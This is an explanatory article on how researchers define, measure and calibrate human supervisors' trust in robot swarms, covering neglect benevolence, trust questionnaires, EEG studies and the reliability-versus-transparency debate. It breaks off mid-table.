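# Human Trust in Robot Swarms: How It Is Measured, Modelled and Calibrated

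## Robot swarms, their supervisors and the meaning of calibrated trust

A robot swarm is a group of robots, often tens or hundreds, whose joint behaviour arises from simple rules that each robot applies to its surroundings and its nearest neighbours. No robot has a plan for the whole group, and no central computer steers each machine. A human supervisor still sets the goal, watches a screen and decides when to step in. That decision depends partly on how much the supervisor trusts the swarm, which can be too much or too little. Since the 2010s, researchers in robotics and in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have tried to define this trust, measure it and match it to what swarms can do.

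Most of their evidence comes from simulations. In the first survey of the field, *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015) reported that most swarms had not yet left the laboratory. That has begun to change. Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* describes 2026 flight trials of SwarmMaster, which lets one operator control a group of drones that work together. In November 2026 the US Department of War announced progress on software to let one operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). Such a fleet is a swarm only if the vehicles coordinate among themselves rather than wait for individual orders.

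### How local rules make a flock

The best-known swarm behaviour is flocking, and the best-known method for producing it comes from Craig Reynolds, who wanted to animate birds for computer graphics. Each simulated bird avoids collisions with its neighbours, matches their velocity and stays near the middle of them. A flock forms from these three rules for individual birds, without any rule for the group as a whole.

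*Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) used a version of these rules for 40 simulated robots. Each robot sensed neighbours within 4 metres. Every two seconds it reset its heading to the average of its own and its neighbours' headings. The operator could also switch on spacing rules, which made each robot move away from neighbours closer than 1.5 metres and towards those farther than 3 metres. The spacing rules counted only a robot's five nearest neighbours.

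An example with three robots in a row shows why reaching agreement takes time. The middle robot senses both of the others, and the outer two sense only the middle one. The operator orders a heading, which the robots receive with errors of −30, 0 and +60 degrees. After one round of averaging, the errors are −15, 10 and 30 degrees. After three rounds, they are roughly 3, 9 and 14. The gap between the outer robots has shrunk from 90 degrees to 11 in six seconds, and the row will settle about 9 degrees off the ordered heading. In a large, loosely connected group, a correction has to pass through many more neighbours, so agreement takes longer.

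Robots in an individually commanded team have explicit goals and plans, often with different roles, and many of them could do useful work alone. A swarm robot usually could not. This difference matters most for the operator. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) discusses a maritime proposal in which a single operator inspects six uncrewed ships every hour, spending ten minutes on each, which leaves no time for a seventh. With a swarm, ordering 400 robots to head east takes the operator no more effort than ordering 40. Kolling and colleagues express this in the notation of computer science as effort of order *n* for *n* independent robots and order 1 for a swarm. They add that real missions often require an operator to split the swarm, and effort then grows with the number of sub-swarms, or faster if the sub-swarms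 interfere with each other.

### Supervising from outside

In supervisory control, automation does the moment-to-moment work while a person sets goals, monitors progress and intervenes. Hussein and Abbass (2018), in *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, distinguish the supervisor, who judges the mission as a whole, from the operator, who controls low-level actions, though much of the swarm literature uses "operator" for both. Kolling and colleagues give three reasons to involve a person: to catch the autonomy's shortcomings, to supply information the robots lack, and to tell the swarm when the goal changes.

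A supervisor has only loose, indirect control over a swarm. They can switch it to a different behaviour, change a parameter of the rules, place a virtual beacon that nearby robots respond to, or steer a few leader robots whose influence then spreads. The robots usually keep following their rules under the conditions the command has changed, and the group's response emerges later. Li (2019) points out in *A Computational Model of Human Trust in Supervisory Control of Robotic Swarms* that this indirectness and the difficulty of reading a swarm's state delay the operator's thinking at several steps. A slow radio link adds further delay. In one condition of the 40-robot experiment, commands took ten seconds to arrive and the picture took another ten to come back, so an operator waited 20 seconds to see any effect.

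Nobody can follow 40 robots one by one, but a summary of the swarm's state may be enough to operate it. Kolling and colleagues describe a foraging experiment in which operators who saw only the swarm's centre and average orientation did about as well as those who saw every robot. Predicting what the swarm will do next is harder. In another experiment they describe, people chose whether to spread out a scattered swarm or gather it together. Their share of correct choices rose from 60% to 80% over 50 trials, so people can learn swarm dynamics, though imperfectly.

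### Why waiting can be the right command

Suppose an operator sends 40 robots east and, four seconds later, sees a ragged group with some robots pointing north-east and others south-east. The robots are still aligning, but the operator thinks the command has failed and sends a second one, a little further to the south. The new command brings new reading errors, so the headings scatter and the robots have to start averaging again. At the simulation's speed of half a metre per second, two robots that set off side by side with headings 90 degrees apart lose sensing contact in under six seconds. After that they can't correct each other, and a few more commands sent too soon may split the flock. If the operator had waited, the robots would probably have lined up.

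A swarm can perform better if the operator lets it settle before giving a new command, an effect Walker and colleagues call *neglect benevolence*. The performance of independent robots, by contrast, is usually assumed to decay the longer an operator ignores them.

Their experiment only partly supports the idea, because waiting made the swarm more cohesive but did not help participants find more targets. Twenty-one participants each guided the swarm around a simulated field holding 40 targets, and a target counted only when six robots sensed it at once. Participants sent about 28 commands on average without delay and about 18 with a 20-second round-trip delay. With the delay, a standard measure of how tightly a network is connected rose from 0.084 to 0.111, but participants found only 16.7 targets, compared with 19.9 without it. The enforced waiting had improved cohesion, while the outdated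 display had hurt the search. When the display also predicted where each robot would be, cohesion stayed high and participants found 18.9 targets, which was statistically indistinguishable from the result without delay.

*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* later gave the idea a formal definition. Kolling and colleagues credit the same line of work with a proof that the effect exists in linear time-invariant systems (those governed by linear equations that do not change over time) and with an algorithm for finding the best moment to send a command. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found that people can learn to approximate that moment, and that displays help when they show the swarm's progress towards agreement.

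For trust this is an awkward property. A swarm can look worst at exactly the moment when the operator should leave it alone.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

The standard definition of trust predates swarm research. For Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, trust is the attitude of someone who counts on an agent to further their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed if it fails. An operator doesn't need to trust a swarm if they know exactly what it will do, or if they lose nothing when it fails. In *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions, Reliance Intentions*, Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues paid participants ten cents for every target the swarm found, partly to give them something to lose.

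Hamdan and colleagues also use a competing definition from the organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. This definition treats trust as an intention, whereas Lee and See treat it as an attitude because other factors affect whether an attitude leads to action. An operator may trust the automation but lack the time to engage it, or may feel more confident steering by hand.

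Trustworthiness, trust and reliance are distinct. Trustworthiness is how far the swarm deserves to be relied on for a given task, whatever anyone feels about it. Trust is the operator's attitude towards the swarm, and reliance is what the operator does, such as accepting its output or leaving it alone. Trust cannot be inferred from a log of interventions alone. An overloaded supervisor may leave a distrusted swarm running because other work is more urgent, and one who trusts the swarm completely may redirect it because headquarters has changed the objective.

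Lee and See sort the information that supports trust into three bases. *Performance* is what the automation does and how well, such as the number of targets it finds. *Process* is how it works, which for a swarm means the local rules and whether they suit the terrain. *Purpose* is why its designers built it and whether the present job falls within that intent. A swarm built to spread out and search an open field may be a poor choice for escorting a convoy, however good its record. Drawing on research about trust between people, Lee and See argue that trust is robust when it has several bases and fragile when it has only one. This is a particular concern for swarms because their process is so hard to see. An operator who does not know that a flock needs time to align can judge it only by how it looks at that moment.

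They also describe trust as part of a loop. The operator reads a display and forms beliefs about the state of the automation, and those beliefs shape trust. Trust combines with workload, self-confidence and perceived risk to produce an intention to rely on the automation or to intervene, and the operator acts on that intention if time and circumstances allow. The action changes what the automation does, the display shows the change, and the cycle begins again.

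Low trust can sustain itself, because people rarely use a system they distrust and so see little that could change their minds. This is especially likely with automation that carries out actions, because an operator can watch it perform only while relying on it. Someone who takes over a swarm's steering for ten minutes learns very little about how well its own search algorithm would have done. High trust can also sustain itself, since people check a trusted system less often and so miss its occasional faults. Feedback from a swarm is also slow, so a supervisor who receives it with a 20-second delay may be losing trust over a disorder that has already cleared up.

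### Calibration, overtrust and undertrust

Calibration is the match between an operator's trust and the swarm's trustworthiness. Lee and See plot trust against the automation's capability, and the two match along the diagonal. Overtrust lies above the diagonal and leads to misuse, while undertrust, which they call distrust, lies below it and leads to disuse.

Trust can match a swarm's capability on average and still be wrong in particular cases, so Lee and See add two further criteria. *Resolution* is how much trust changes when capability changes. A supervisor's trust has poor resolution if it barely changes when a highly capable swarm becomes almost useless. *Specificity* is whether trust is matched to the right part of the system at the right time. A supervisor whose trust has high specificity might trust a swarm in open ground, doubt it among buildings, and notice when that judgement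 should change. If specificity is low, the supervisor may trust every robot less because a few are broken.

According to Hamdan and colleagues, undertrust can make an operator abort a swarm's mission too early. For example, a search swarm might bunch up at a narrow passage before spreading out again on the far side. An operator who sees the jam and recalls the robots leaves the area beyond unsearched. Hamdan and colleagues describe overtrust as failing to abandon a swarm when one should. For example, half the robots might stop working while the rest still flock neatly across the screen. The operator lets them finish and reports the area clear, although the robots' sensors never covered much of it.

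Other kinds of automation have produced real cases of both too much trust and too little. Lee and See recount how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, and how operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) offers weaker evidence because it simulated the people as well as the robots. Teams with unreliable robots completed only 33% of their tasks yet ended with the highest average trust of any scenario, 73, compared with 61 in a high-workload scenario where teams completed 51%. This shows that plausible rules for trust can produce overtrust, but not how often human supervisors trust robots too much.

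Researchers often judge calibration by operators' decisions. The maritime review uses categories from signal detection theory, a method for scoring yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty. For a swarm, this means a well-calibrated operator accepts its output when it is right (correct acceptance) and rejects it when it is wrong (correct rejection). This method counts observable decisions, but it measures reliance, and an operator can decide correctly for reasons unrelated to trust.

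### Four ways to get trust right

Researchers have proposed four ways to bring trust and trustworthiness together, which differ in what they try to change. The most direct is to make swarms reliable and transparent, so that an operator can see what the group is doing, why, and what it will do next. The operator's trust should then match how trustworthy the swarm is. This assumes that seeing more helps people judge the swarm better, rather than only making them more comfortable with it.

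Others would keep the operator in control and limit the swarm's level of autonomy, meaning how much it decides for itself, so that people have to take less on trust. The obvious objection is neglect benevolence. A swarm sometimes only needs time, and an operator with more control has more chances to interrupt it.

A more ambitious proposal is for the system to estimate the operator's trust and respond to it. Li gives the example of an autopilot that detects falling trust and then flies more defensively or explains more of its behaviour. The same technique could just as easily raise trust in a system that does not warrant it.

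The remaining option is to do most of the work before the mission. Engineers test what the swarm can do and under which conditions, then give the operator those limits to rely on instead of impressions formed while watching the screen. This is difficult because the group's behaviour arises from local rules and nobody specified it directly. Testers have to discover it, and a change of terrain or the loss of a few dozen robots may produce behaviour that no test covered.

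## How trust in a swarm is measured and whether it predicts behaviour

Testing any of these proposals requires measuring how much the operator trusts the swarm. Trust is an attitude, so researchers infer it from what operators report, what they do or how their bodies react. Most of the instruments come from work on single robots and other machines, and their results don't always match. In one experiment with 256 simulated robots, participants' ratings of the swarm were almost unrelated to how soon they intervened.

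### Questionnaires after a trial

Surveys are the most common way to measure trust in automation, according to Hussein and Abbass, but researchers vary widely in which survey they use. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a systematic review of research on human-robot interaction (HRI), found that 26.5% of the articles used questions written for the particular study and only 20.6% used validated instruments.

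Several swarm researchers have used Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI. Respondents estimate what percentage of the time a robot will, for example, be dependable, malfunction or follow directions. The full version has 40 items and the short version has 14. Researchers reverse the scores for items that describe faults, then average all the scores to get a result from 0 to 100%.

The short version mostly measures performance. None of its 14 items covers what Lee and See call purpose, or an operator's unease at seeing a disordered swarm. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes the scale as a reflective judgement of how well a system performs, and pairs it with an industrial scale on which people report, for example, whether the robot's movements made them uneasy. The HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024) rates the scale's development at 31% (four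 of thirteen criteria), partly because Schaefer's paper neither defines trust nor reports the scale's reliability.

Some items fit a swarm badly. Respondents judge how often the robot will "communicate with people" or "perform exactly as instructed", but a swarm can't speak and follows instructions only loosely. In *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021) had 16 people use the 14-item scale to rate a single robot that guides people out of a burning building, and let them mark items as not applicable. On average, participants marked about 15% of the items this way, and almost a third of participants marked the item about communicating with people.

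Most researchers don't let respondents mark items as inapplicable. In a second study, with 126 people, the items that respondents often judged inapplicable also drew more answers of 0%, which could lower a score for reasons unrelated to trust. If twelve items average 70% and the other two get 0% because they make no sense for a swarm, the overall score drops to 60%. The distortion may be small, since Chita-Tegmark and colleagues found no significant difference in overall scores between people who could skip items and people who could not. However, they tested single robots, and nobody seems to have repeated the check with a swarm.

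Lyons and Guznov's reliance-intention scale, from *Individual differences in human–machine trust* (2019), measures the respondent's willingness to depend on a robot rather than the robot's qualities. Operators rate their agreement with statements about depending on the system, and a four-item version is quick enough to use after every trial. The items suit different kinds of machine. In the evacuation study, people marked only 2% of a ten-item version as not applicable to the robot. But one of the four statements, "I think using the swarm will lead to positive outcomes", is closer to a forecast than an intention, because an operator can agree with it without intending to rely on the swarm.

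A questionnaire filled in after a trial reduces the whole trial to one number. An operator who lost trust in the swarm after one minute and regained it by the third may give the same answer as one whose trust never changed. This is a serious limitation for swarm studies because the most important moments are often the few seconds of disorder after a command.

### Ratings during the task

Researchers can record such changes by asking for ratings while the swarm is moving. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025), 51 people supervised a ring of simulated robots that searched a square 50 kilometres across for 30 survivors. Participants controlled the width of the ring, which moved faster when wide but detected survivors more reliably when narrow. They filled in the 14-item scale before each session to give a starting value, then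 reported every rise or fall in their trust in steps of five percentage points. The simulation paused if they made no report for 45 seconds.

*An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference* (2025) describes an experiment in which ten students watched a simulated robot arm and moved an on-screen slider whenever their trust in it changed. The arm placed coloured cubes on a rack, with an accuracy that switched between 90% and 30%. Each student made between 66 and 281 reports over about an hour. On the slider's scale from 0 to 1, one student never went above about 0.6 and another never went above about 0.8. The same position can therefore mean different things for different people, so the study compares each participant only with themselves.

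A slider yields a curve of trust over time instead of a single number, but using it takes attention away from the swarm. An untouched slider is also ambiguous, since the operator's trust may be steady or the operator may be busy. The forced pause removes this ambiguity, but it reminds people every 45 seconds that the experimenter is interested in their trust. It also gives them more time to think than they would have while the swarm was moving. Hussein and Abbass consider surveys too intrusive for measuring trust in real time during a mission, and the same objection applies to frequent prompts.

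### Choosing between two swarms

People may find it easier to say which of two swarms they trust more than to rate their trust in each one with a number. Vella, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Individual and Team Trust Preferences for Robotic Swarm Behaviors*, based a measure of trust on such choices. Forty-three people answered an online survey with videos of five behaviours: robots circling, moving together as a herd, following a leader, forming a square and forming a line. Each person compared the first four behaviours in all six pairs and could then judge four optional pairs.

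A neural network first turns each video into a list of numbers, so that every behaviour becomes a point in a space where similar-looking videos should lie close together. Each choice then cuts that space in half. If someone trusts behaviour x₁ more than x₂, the method assumes that their ideal behaviour lies nearer to x₁. The boundary runs midway between the two points, at right angles to the line joining them. In symbols, the half that survives contains every point x for which

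a · x ≤ b, where a = x₂ − x₁ and b = a · (x₁ + x₂)/2.

The next choice removes part of what is left. After several choices the remaining region is usually a many-sided shape, and its centre represents the most trusted behaviour. Vella and colleagues use the Chebyshev centre, the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the region. A computer finds it by making the radius r as large as possible while keeping a · x + r‖a‖ ≤ b for every choice, where ‖a‖ is the length of a.

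Suppose the space has only two dimensions, and the other four behaviours lie 4 units east, 2 west, 4 north and 2 south of leader-following. If a person trusts leader-following more than each of the others, the boundaries fall halfway to them, at 2 units east, 1 west, 2 north and 1 south. The centre of the resulting square is the estimate of the person's most trusted behaviour. It lies half a unit east and half a unit north of leader-following, so it is a behaviour the person never saw.

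Being able to go beyond the videos would appeal to a designer, but it depends on the map. Vella and colleagues checked that the network gives a video different numbers when it is played backwards, so its numbers depend on the order of events. That check doesn't establish whether behaviours the network places close together also look alike to a person. If they don't, the halfway boundary is in the wrong place.

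Choices can also fail to produce an answer. If a person trusts herding more than circling, circling more than the square, and the square more than herding, there may be no region in which all three choices hold. If the choices are too few or badly spread, the region can be unbounded. Vella and colleagues could find centres only for participants whose regions were bounded. Of these centres, 54% fell within one estimated standard deviation of the group's average, compared with 68% expected for a normal distribution, and all fell within two. Vella and colleagues seem to overstate the fit to a normal distribution when they call it a good match.

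The method has a more basic weakness for calibration, because a choice between two swarms shows which one a respondent trusts more but not how much they trust either. Someone who would never rely on either swarm still has to pick one, and their recorded choice looks the same as that of someone who would happily rely on both. The choices therefore cannot show whether trust is too high or too low. Respondents also had nothing to lose if a swarm failed, so it is doubtful that their choices involved trust as Lee and See define it.

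Respondents in the study by Vella and colleagues may have chosen the swarm they liked. In *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (Miyauchi, Groß and Chen, 2026), 90 online observers rated simulated robot teams, and their preferences followed how friendly and capable a team seemed much more closely than how fast it finished. Vella and colleagues deliberately left "trust" undefined to avoid leading people, so their question did little to prevent respondents from answering according to what they liked. Their comparison with the 14-item scale can't show whether this happened, because respondents completed that scale only for leader-following.

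### What operators do

Recording behaviour requires no extra effort from the operator, and behaviour is what mission planners ultimately care about. Experimenters can count interventions, time them, or record whether the operator accepts or rejects the swarm's output. Some also ask for a trust rating at each intervention, which at least measures the attitude and the action within the same few seconds.

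Of these, the decision to accept or reject is the easiest to interpret. For example, a habit of accepting everything shows up as a low rate of correct rejections. But the task is artificial, because a supervisor watching a flock cross a field mostly has continual small opportunities to intervene and no output to approve.

Interventions suit that stream better but have many causes. An operator may narrow a search formation because they doubt it, or because the swarm has just found survivors and they want a closer look. Data from the experiment by Williams and colleagues could help separate these causes, since the software logged every change to the formation's width alongside the trust reports. They published how well their models predict trust, but not how well trust predicted the changes in width.

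Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller surveyed experiments on trust calibration across many kinds of automation and found that the way researchers measured calibration often limited what they could conclude. An interface that makes people intervene less improves calibration only if they were intervening too much before.

### Gaze, skin and brain signals

Bodily measures could track trust continuously without interrupting the operator. Eye-tracking is usually based on the idea that people look less often at a machine they trust. But an operator may also stare at a swarm because it is puzzling or because a target is near, and with 256 robots on the screen, it is hard to tell which ones the operator is checking. Two of the experiments described here recorded gaze, but neither used it to estimate trust.

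Skin conductance and heart rate respond to all kinds of effort and stress. In *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), average trust ratings fell from 5.90 to 4.88 when the experimenters removed physical co-presence. Workload rose at the same time, and skin conductance, heart rate, heart-rate variability and blink rate all changed. The physiological measures alone could not have shown whether operators trusted less or were working harder.

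Researchers have also tried to measure trust with electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages through electrodes on the scalp. In *Extracting Human Levels of Trust in Human–Swarm Interaction Using EEG Signals*, Orozco and Artemiadis (2024) showed seven people a simulated swarm trying to reach a target within 25 seconds, and obtained usable recordings from six. Each person watched 15 trials, five for each of three swarm behaviours. The swarm never reached the target in the "explore" trials, but always did in the "flock" and "surround" trials. They labelled the explore trials "low trust" and the rest "high trust". A classifier trained separately for each person matched these labels in 89 of the 90 trials.

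Those labels describe the swarm, though, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the swarm. The exploring robots were green and scattered, while the flocking robots, which were blue, and the surrounding robots, which were red, moved towards the target. A classifier that had learned only motion or colour would have scored just as well. *On the effect of swarm collective behavior on human perception*, an earlier EEG experiment, found that a supervisor's brain activity varies with how tightly a swarm holds together.

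Orozco and Artemiadis reply that the differences appeared in frontal and occipital regions that other researchers had linked to trust. This evidence is weak because the occipital region processes vision and should respond to different-looking swarms anyway. In interviews afterwards, all six participants did say they trusted the red and blue swarms and distrusted the green one. Ruling out the simpler explanation, that the brain was responding to the swarms' appearance, would require swarms that look alike and differ only in whether the viewer has reason to trust them.

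The robot-arm study avoids this problem by training its models on each person's slider ratings. Measures of how different brain regions synchronise predicted the ratings better than signal strength did, although the gain varied from a few per cent for some participants to more than half for one. The models did worst for people who reported changes most often and in the largest steps, for whom a running estimate would be most useful. A model trained on slider ratings also can't correct for anything the slider fails to capture.

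### Stated trust and the moment of intervention

To find out whether stated trust predicts action, researchers have to measure both in the same people. Only 23.5% of the articles in the systematic review combined different kinds of measure. The clearest test among swarm experiments is Hamdan and colleagues' 2021 study.

The study recruited 26 people from the general population of a city in the American Midwest and used data from the 23 with complete records. In six three-minute trials, presented in random order, each participant watched a swarm of 256 simulated robots search for 50 targets in an area with 30 no-fly zones. One minute into each trial, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 50% of the robots stopped working. From then on, the participant could change the swarm's heading once.

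After each trial, participants filled in the four reliance-intention items and three items on trustworthiness, one for each of Lee and See's bases. They rated whether the swarm was reliable (performance), whether it kept to stable principles (process) and whether it "had my best interests in mind" (purpose). The purpose item seems poorly suited to a flock. A similar problem arose in the evacuation study, where 43% of the people who rated the robot on the word "benevolent" had considered the word inapplicable to robots of any kind.

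Hamdan and colleagues expected participants to trust a more damaged swarm less and to redirect it sooner. The averages lean that way but jump around:

| Robots lost | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Intention to rely (1–5) | Seconds before changing heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.67 | 3.60 | 33.3 |
| 10% | 3.36 | 3.39 | 19.1 |
| 15% | 3.27 | 3.13 | 25.0 |
| 20% | 3.41 | 3.37 | 26.0 |
| 25% | 3.12 | 3.05 | 28.5 |
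| 50% | 3.09 | 3.22 | 14.2 |

None of the three measures differed significantly across the levels of damage. The two questionnaires correlated with each other, at 0.35 on average, but had little or no correlation with how long people waited before intervening (−0.01 for trustworthiness and −0.10 for intention to rely). If people who trust the swarm more wait longer, both correlations with waiting time should have been clearly positive.

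Damage may still make a difference. The pandemic cut data collection short, and the authors calculated that the experiment could reliably detect only effects that explained at least about 5% of the variance. The effects they observed explained 3 to 4%. The calculation was also optimistic, because it assumed sphericity, a statistical condition that the data violated. An earlier experiment with recorded swarms had found that people's intentions to rely on the swarm fell as more robots failed, and the new averages are compatible with that finding.

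The near-zero correlations are also imprecise. A single correlation of −0.10 among 23 people has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.5 to 0.3. Having six trials per person narrows this interval by an amount that depends on how similar each person's trials were. The standard deviation of the time participants took to steer was larger than the mean at every level of damage, which suggests that many steered almost at once while a few waited for most of the trial. Hamdan and colleagues do not explain how they scored trials in which someone never steered.

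It is unclear what a late intervention means, and this harder problem would remain even with more participants. Hamdan and colleagues interpret waiting as a sign of trust, reasoning that the participant was letting the swarm settle, as neglect benevolence recommends. But each participant had only one command. Someone who distrusted the swarm might save the command for an emergency, while someone who trusted the swarm might use it early to send the robots towards a promising area. With ten cents at stake for each target, steering early could simply be a good strategy. Others may have waited because they were confused.

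Changing the swarm's heading is a doubtful sign of distrust, because the participant still relies on the robots to hold together, avoid the no-fly zones and detect targets.

The timing of the ratings adds to the problem. Participants steered the swarm during the trial but rated their trust afterwards, so the ratings also reflect what the swarm did after they steered it. For example, a participant might see robots failing, lose trust and redirect the swarm within five seconds. If the swarm then found a cluster of targets, the participant might give it a high rating. The data would pair a quick intervention with high trust, even though a loss of trust caused the intervention. Enough such cases could completely hide a real link between trust and intervention.

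*Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions* (2020) reports that trust carried part of the effect of a swarm's reliability on whether people relied on it. The experiment measured reliance by decisions to accept or reject, and it too found no significant effect of reliability on response time. This result and that of Hamdan and colleagues seem to conflict, but both can be right, because stated trust may predict whether people accept a swarm's output but hardly predict how quickly they act.

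### An experiment that could settle the matter

To show that trust affects behaviour, an experimenter has to change trust without changing the swarm on the screen. One way is to have half the participants first work with a swarm that usually succeeds and the other half with one that often fails. Everyone would then see the same series of episodes, including some in which a healthy swarm looks ragged and some in which a failing swarm looks tidy.

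A test of whether trust predicts behaviour would have participants rate their trust just before each decision instead of after the trial. They would then accept or reject the swarm's output, with money at stake and a right answer known to the experimenter. In separate trials they could steer the swarm as often as they liked, so they would have no reason to save a single command for later. The experimenter would skip the rating on a random half of all trials to check whether asking about trust changes what people do. A second task, sometimes easy and sometimes hard, would show how much of participants' waiting comes from being busy.

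Suppose two groups judge the same episodes of swarm behaviour, but one group has had better experience with the swarm. If trust affects behaviour, that group should accept more of the episodes, including the bad ones, and trust ratings should account for most of the difference. If the groups behave differently but their ratings don't explain why, experience affects behaviour through something the questionnaire doesn't measure, such as habit. If the groups rate the swarm differently but behave the same, stated trust predicts behaviour poorly, and designers should stop using it as a substitute for behaviour.

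The sample would have to be much larger than 23. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 across people with the usual 80% power takes about 85 participants, and a correlation of 0.2 takes about 194. Having each person make repeated decisions would help show whether people act differently when their own trust changes, which is closer to what a swarm's designer needs to know.

At least part of the experiment should use physical robots. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) found that people working beside a real robot based their trust on its presence and on what they could see for themselves, while people in the virtual version based theirs on how reliable the robot's alerts were. Swarm supervisors usually sit at a screen, so the virtual results may apply better to them. But a link between trust and action found in simulation might not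 hold for someone standing in the field with drones overhead.

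## Reliability or transparency as the basis for trust

An operator can base trust in a swarm on how often it has been right or on what they can see of how it reaches its results. Most people probably use both, but designers disagree about which deserves more effort. Some would make the swarm as reliable as possible and let trust follow. Others argue that a good record makes people stop checking, so operators also need a transparent interface.

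### The case for the record

An operator can use a swarm's record to judge its reliability without understanding the robots' rules. If a search swarm was right about 90 of its last 100 reported targets in similar terrain, the operator has a reasonable estimate of how likely the next report is to be right. Most airline passengers rely on autopilots in the same way. This approach suits swarms well because each robot's local rules explain so little about how the group will perform. Someone who knows exactly how each robot averages its neighbours' headings still can't say whether the group will find the survivors in a particular valley.

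A more reliable swarm gets better results, whereas seeing more of a swarm may only reassure the operator. People seem to respond to results. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Swarm Motion on Human Trust* (2025) describes 20 trials in which novices used a swarm that ran a cloakroom. The robots performed equally well whether they moved in a grid-like pattern or more organically. Performance and reliability mattered more to trust than the style of motion, though the motion did affect how predictable the swarm seemed. With only 20 trials, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of motion on trust.

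Those who defend reliability as the basis for trust can also answer the complaint that a good record makes people stop checking. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) explain the decline in checking with theories of supervisory monitoring, which hold that people look at information when its expected value justifies the effort. The more reliable the automation, the less a check is worth. An operator who examined every output of a nearly perfect swarm would have no time for anything else.

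### The case for seeing how the swarm works

A swarm's track record is an average over past cases, so an operator can't use it to predict which of the next ten outputs will be wrong. The record may also stop applying if the terrain changes or robots fail, and a new swarm doesn't have one. An operator who can see where the robots have been might notice, for example, that none of them entered a wood.

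The more serious worry is that people check a system less often once they trust it. A swarm's human supervisor is there partly to catch its mistakes, and a good record makes the supervisor less likely to catch them.

Transparency may also affect whether people agree to use a swarm at all. The review *Towards applied swarm robotics* partly attributes regulators' and operators' reluctance to uncertainty about how swarms will behave, which is worse when collective decisions are opaque.

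### Two experiments on reliability and transparency

Aya Hussein, Sondoss Elsawah and Hussein Abbass published two experiments in 2020 that bear on this disagreement. *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions* reports one of them, in which 32 people supervised a swarm of drones on foraging missions. The drones sensed potential targets, the swarm recommended whether to collect each one, and the participant accepted or rejected the recommendation. The experimenters varied how often the recommendations were right and recorded how participants' trust and decisions changed.

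When the swarm was more reliable, participants accepted a larger share of both its correct and its wrong recommendations. The evidence that trust explained part of this rise in reliance comes from a within-subject mediation analysis, which compares each person's responses under high and low reliability. It measures how much trust rises with reliability and tests whether reliance rises most in the people whose trust rises most.

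Suppose, for illustration, that greater reliability raises trust by 10 points on average, and that each extra point of trust is associated with half a percentage point more reliance. Trust then accounts for 10 × 0.5 = 5 percentage points of the increase in reliance. If reliance rose by 8 percentage points in total, the other 3 came from something other than trust.

The experimenters controlled the swarm's reliability but did not directly control trust. Participants who noticed the improvement sooner might have both reported more trust and accepted more recommendations, even if neither caused the other. The analysis is therefore stronger evidence that trust helps predict reliance than that trust causes it.

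The second experiment, reported by Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass in *The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction*, varied transparency as well as reliability while 32 participants performed swarm tasks. Higher trust was associated with more reliance and faster responses, whether it was based on reliability or transparency. Trust based on reliability was also associated with lower rates of correct rejection, meaning that participants caught fewer errors, while trust based on transparency was associated with higher rates.

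Gegoff and colleagues summarise what appears to be the same experiment. They give the reliability levels as 70% and 90%, and describe the conditions only as with and without transparency. Higher reliability led participants to accept more advice without verifying it, including more wrong advice. Transparency made their decisions more accurate and raised trust.

The result supports the argument for transparency, since people whose trust rests on understanding seem better able to spot a bad recommendation. Hussein and colleagues go further, concluding that transparency is necessary when people take part in a swarm's decisions, especially when the swarm is highly reliable. The evidence that transparency matters more with a highly reliable swarm is thin. In the summary by Gegoff and colleagues, transparency and reliability did not interact on any measure, so transparency helped about as much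 with the less reliable swarm as with the more reliable one. The sample was also small, and a 90% reliable swarm makes few errors to catch. If a participant sees only ten wrong recommendations, one extra mistake moves their correct rejection rate by ten percentage points.

A fall in correct rejections also does not mean that people have become worse at judging the swarm. They may simply have become more willing to say yes. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities with two quantities:

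d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

H is the share of correct advice a person accepts, F is the share of wrong advice they accept, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the person distinguishes correct advice from wrong advice. Bias, c, becomes more negative as the person becomes more inclined to agree with advice.

For example, someone who accepts 84% of correct advice and 31% of wrong advice has a d′ of about 1.5. If they later accept 93% and 50%, their d′ is still about 1.5, although their correct rejection rate has fallen from 69% to 50%. They distinguish correct from wrong advice as well as before, but they accept more of both. This change is sensible if the swarm is usually right, unless accepting wrong advice has very serious consequences. It would also produce the pattern in the first experiment, where correct acceptances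 rose and correct rejections fell.

### An illustrative example of checking

An example with invented figures shows why the rate of correct rejections can mislead. Suppose that an operator checks some of a swarm's outputs at random and accepts the rest, and that a check always reveals whether an output is right.

| | 60% reliable swarm | 90% reliable swarm |
|---|---|---|
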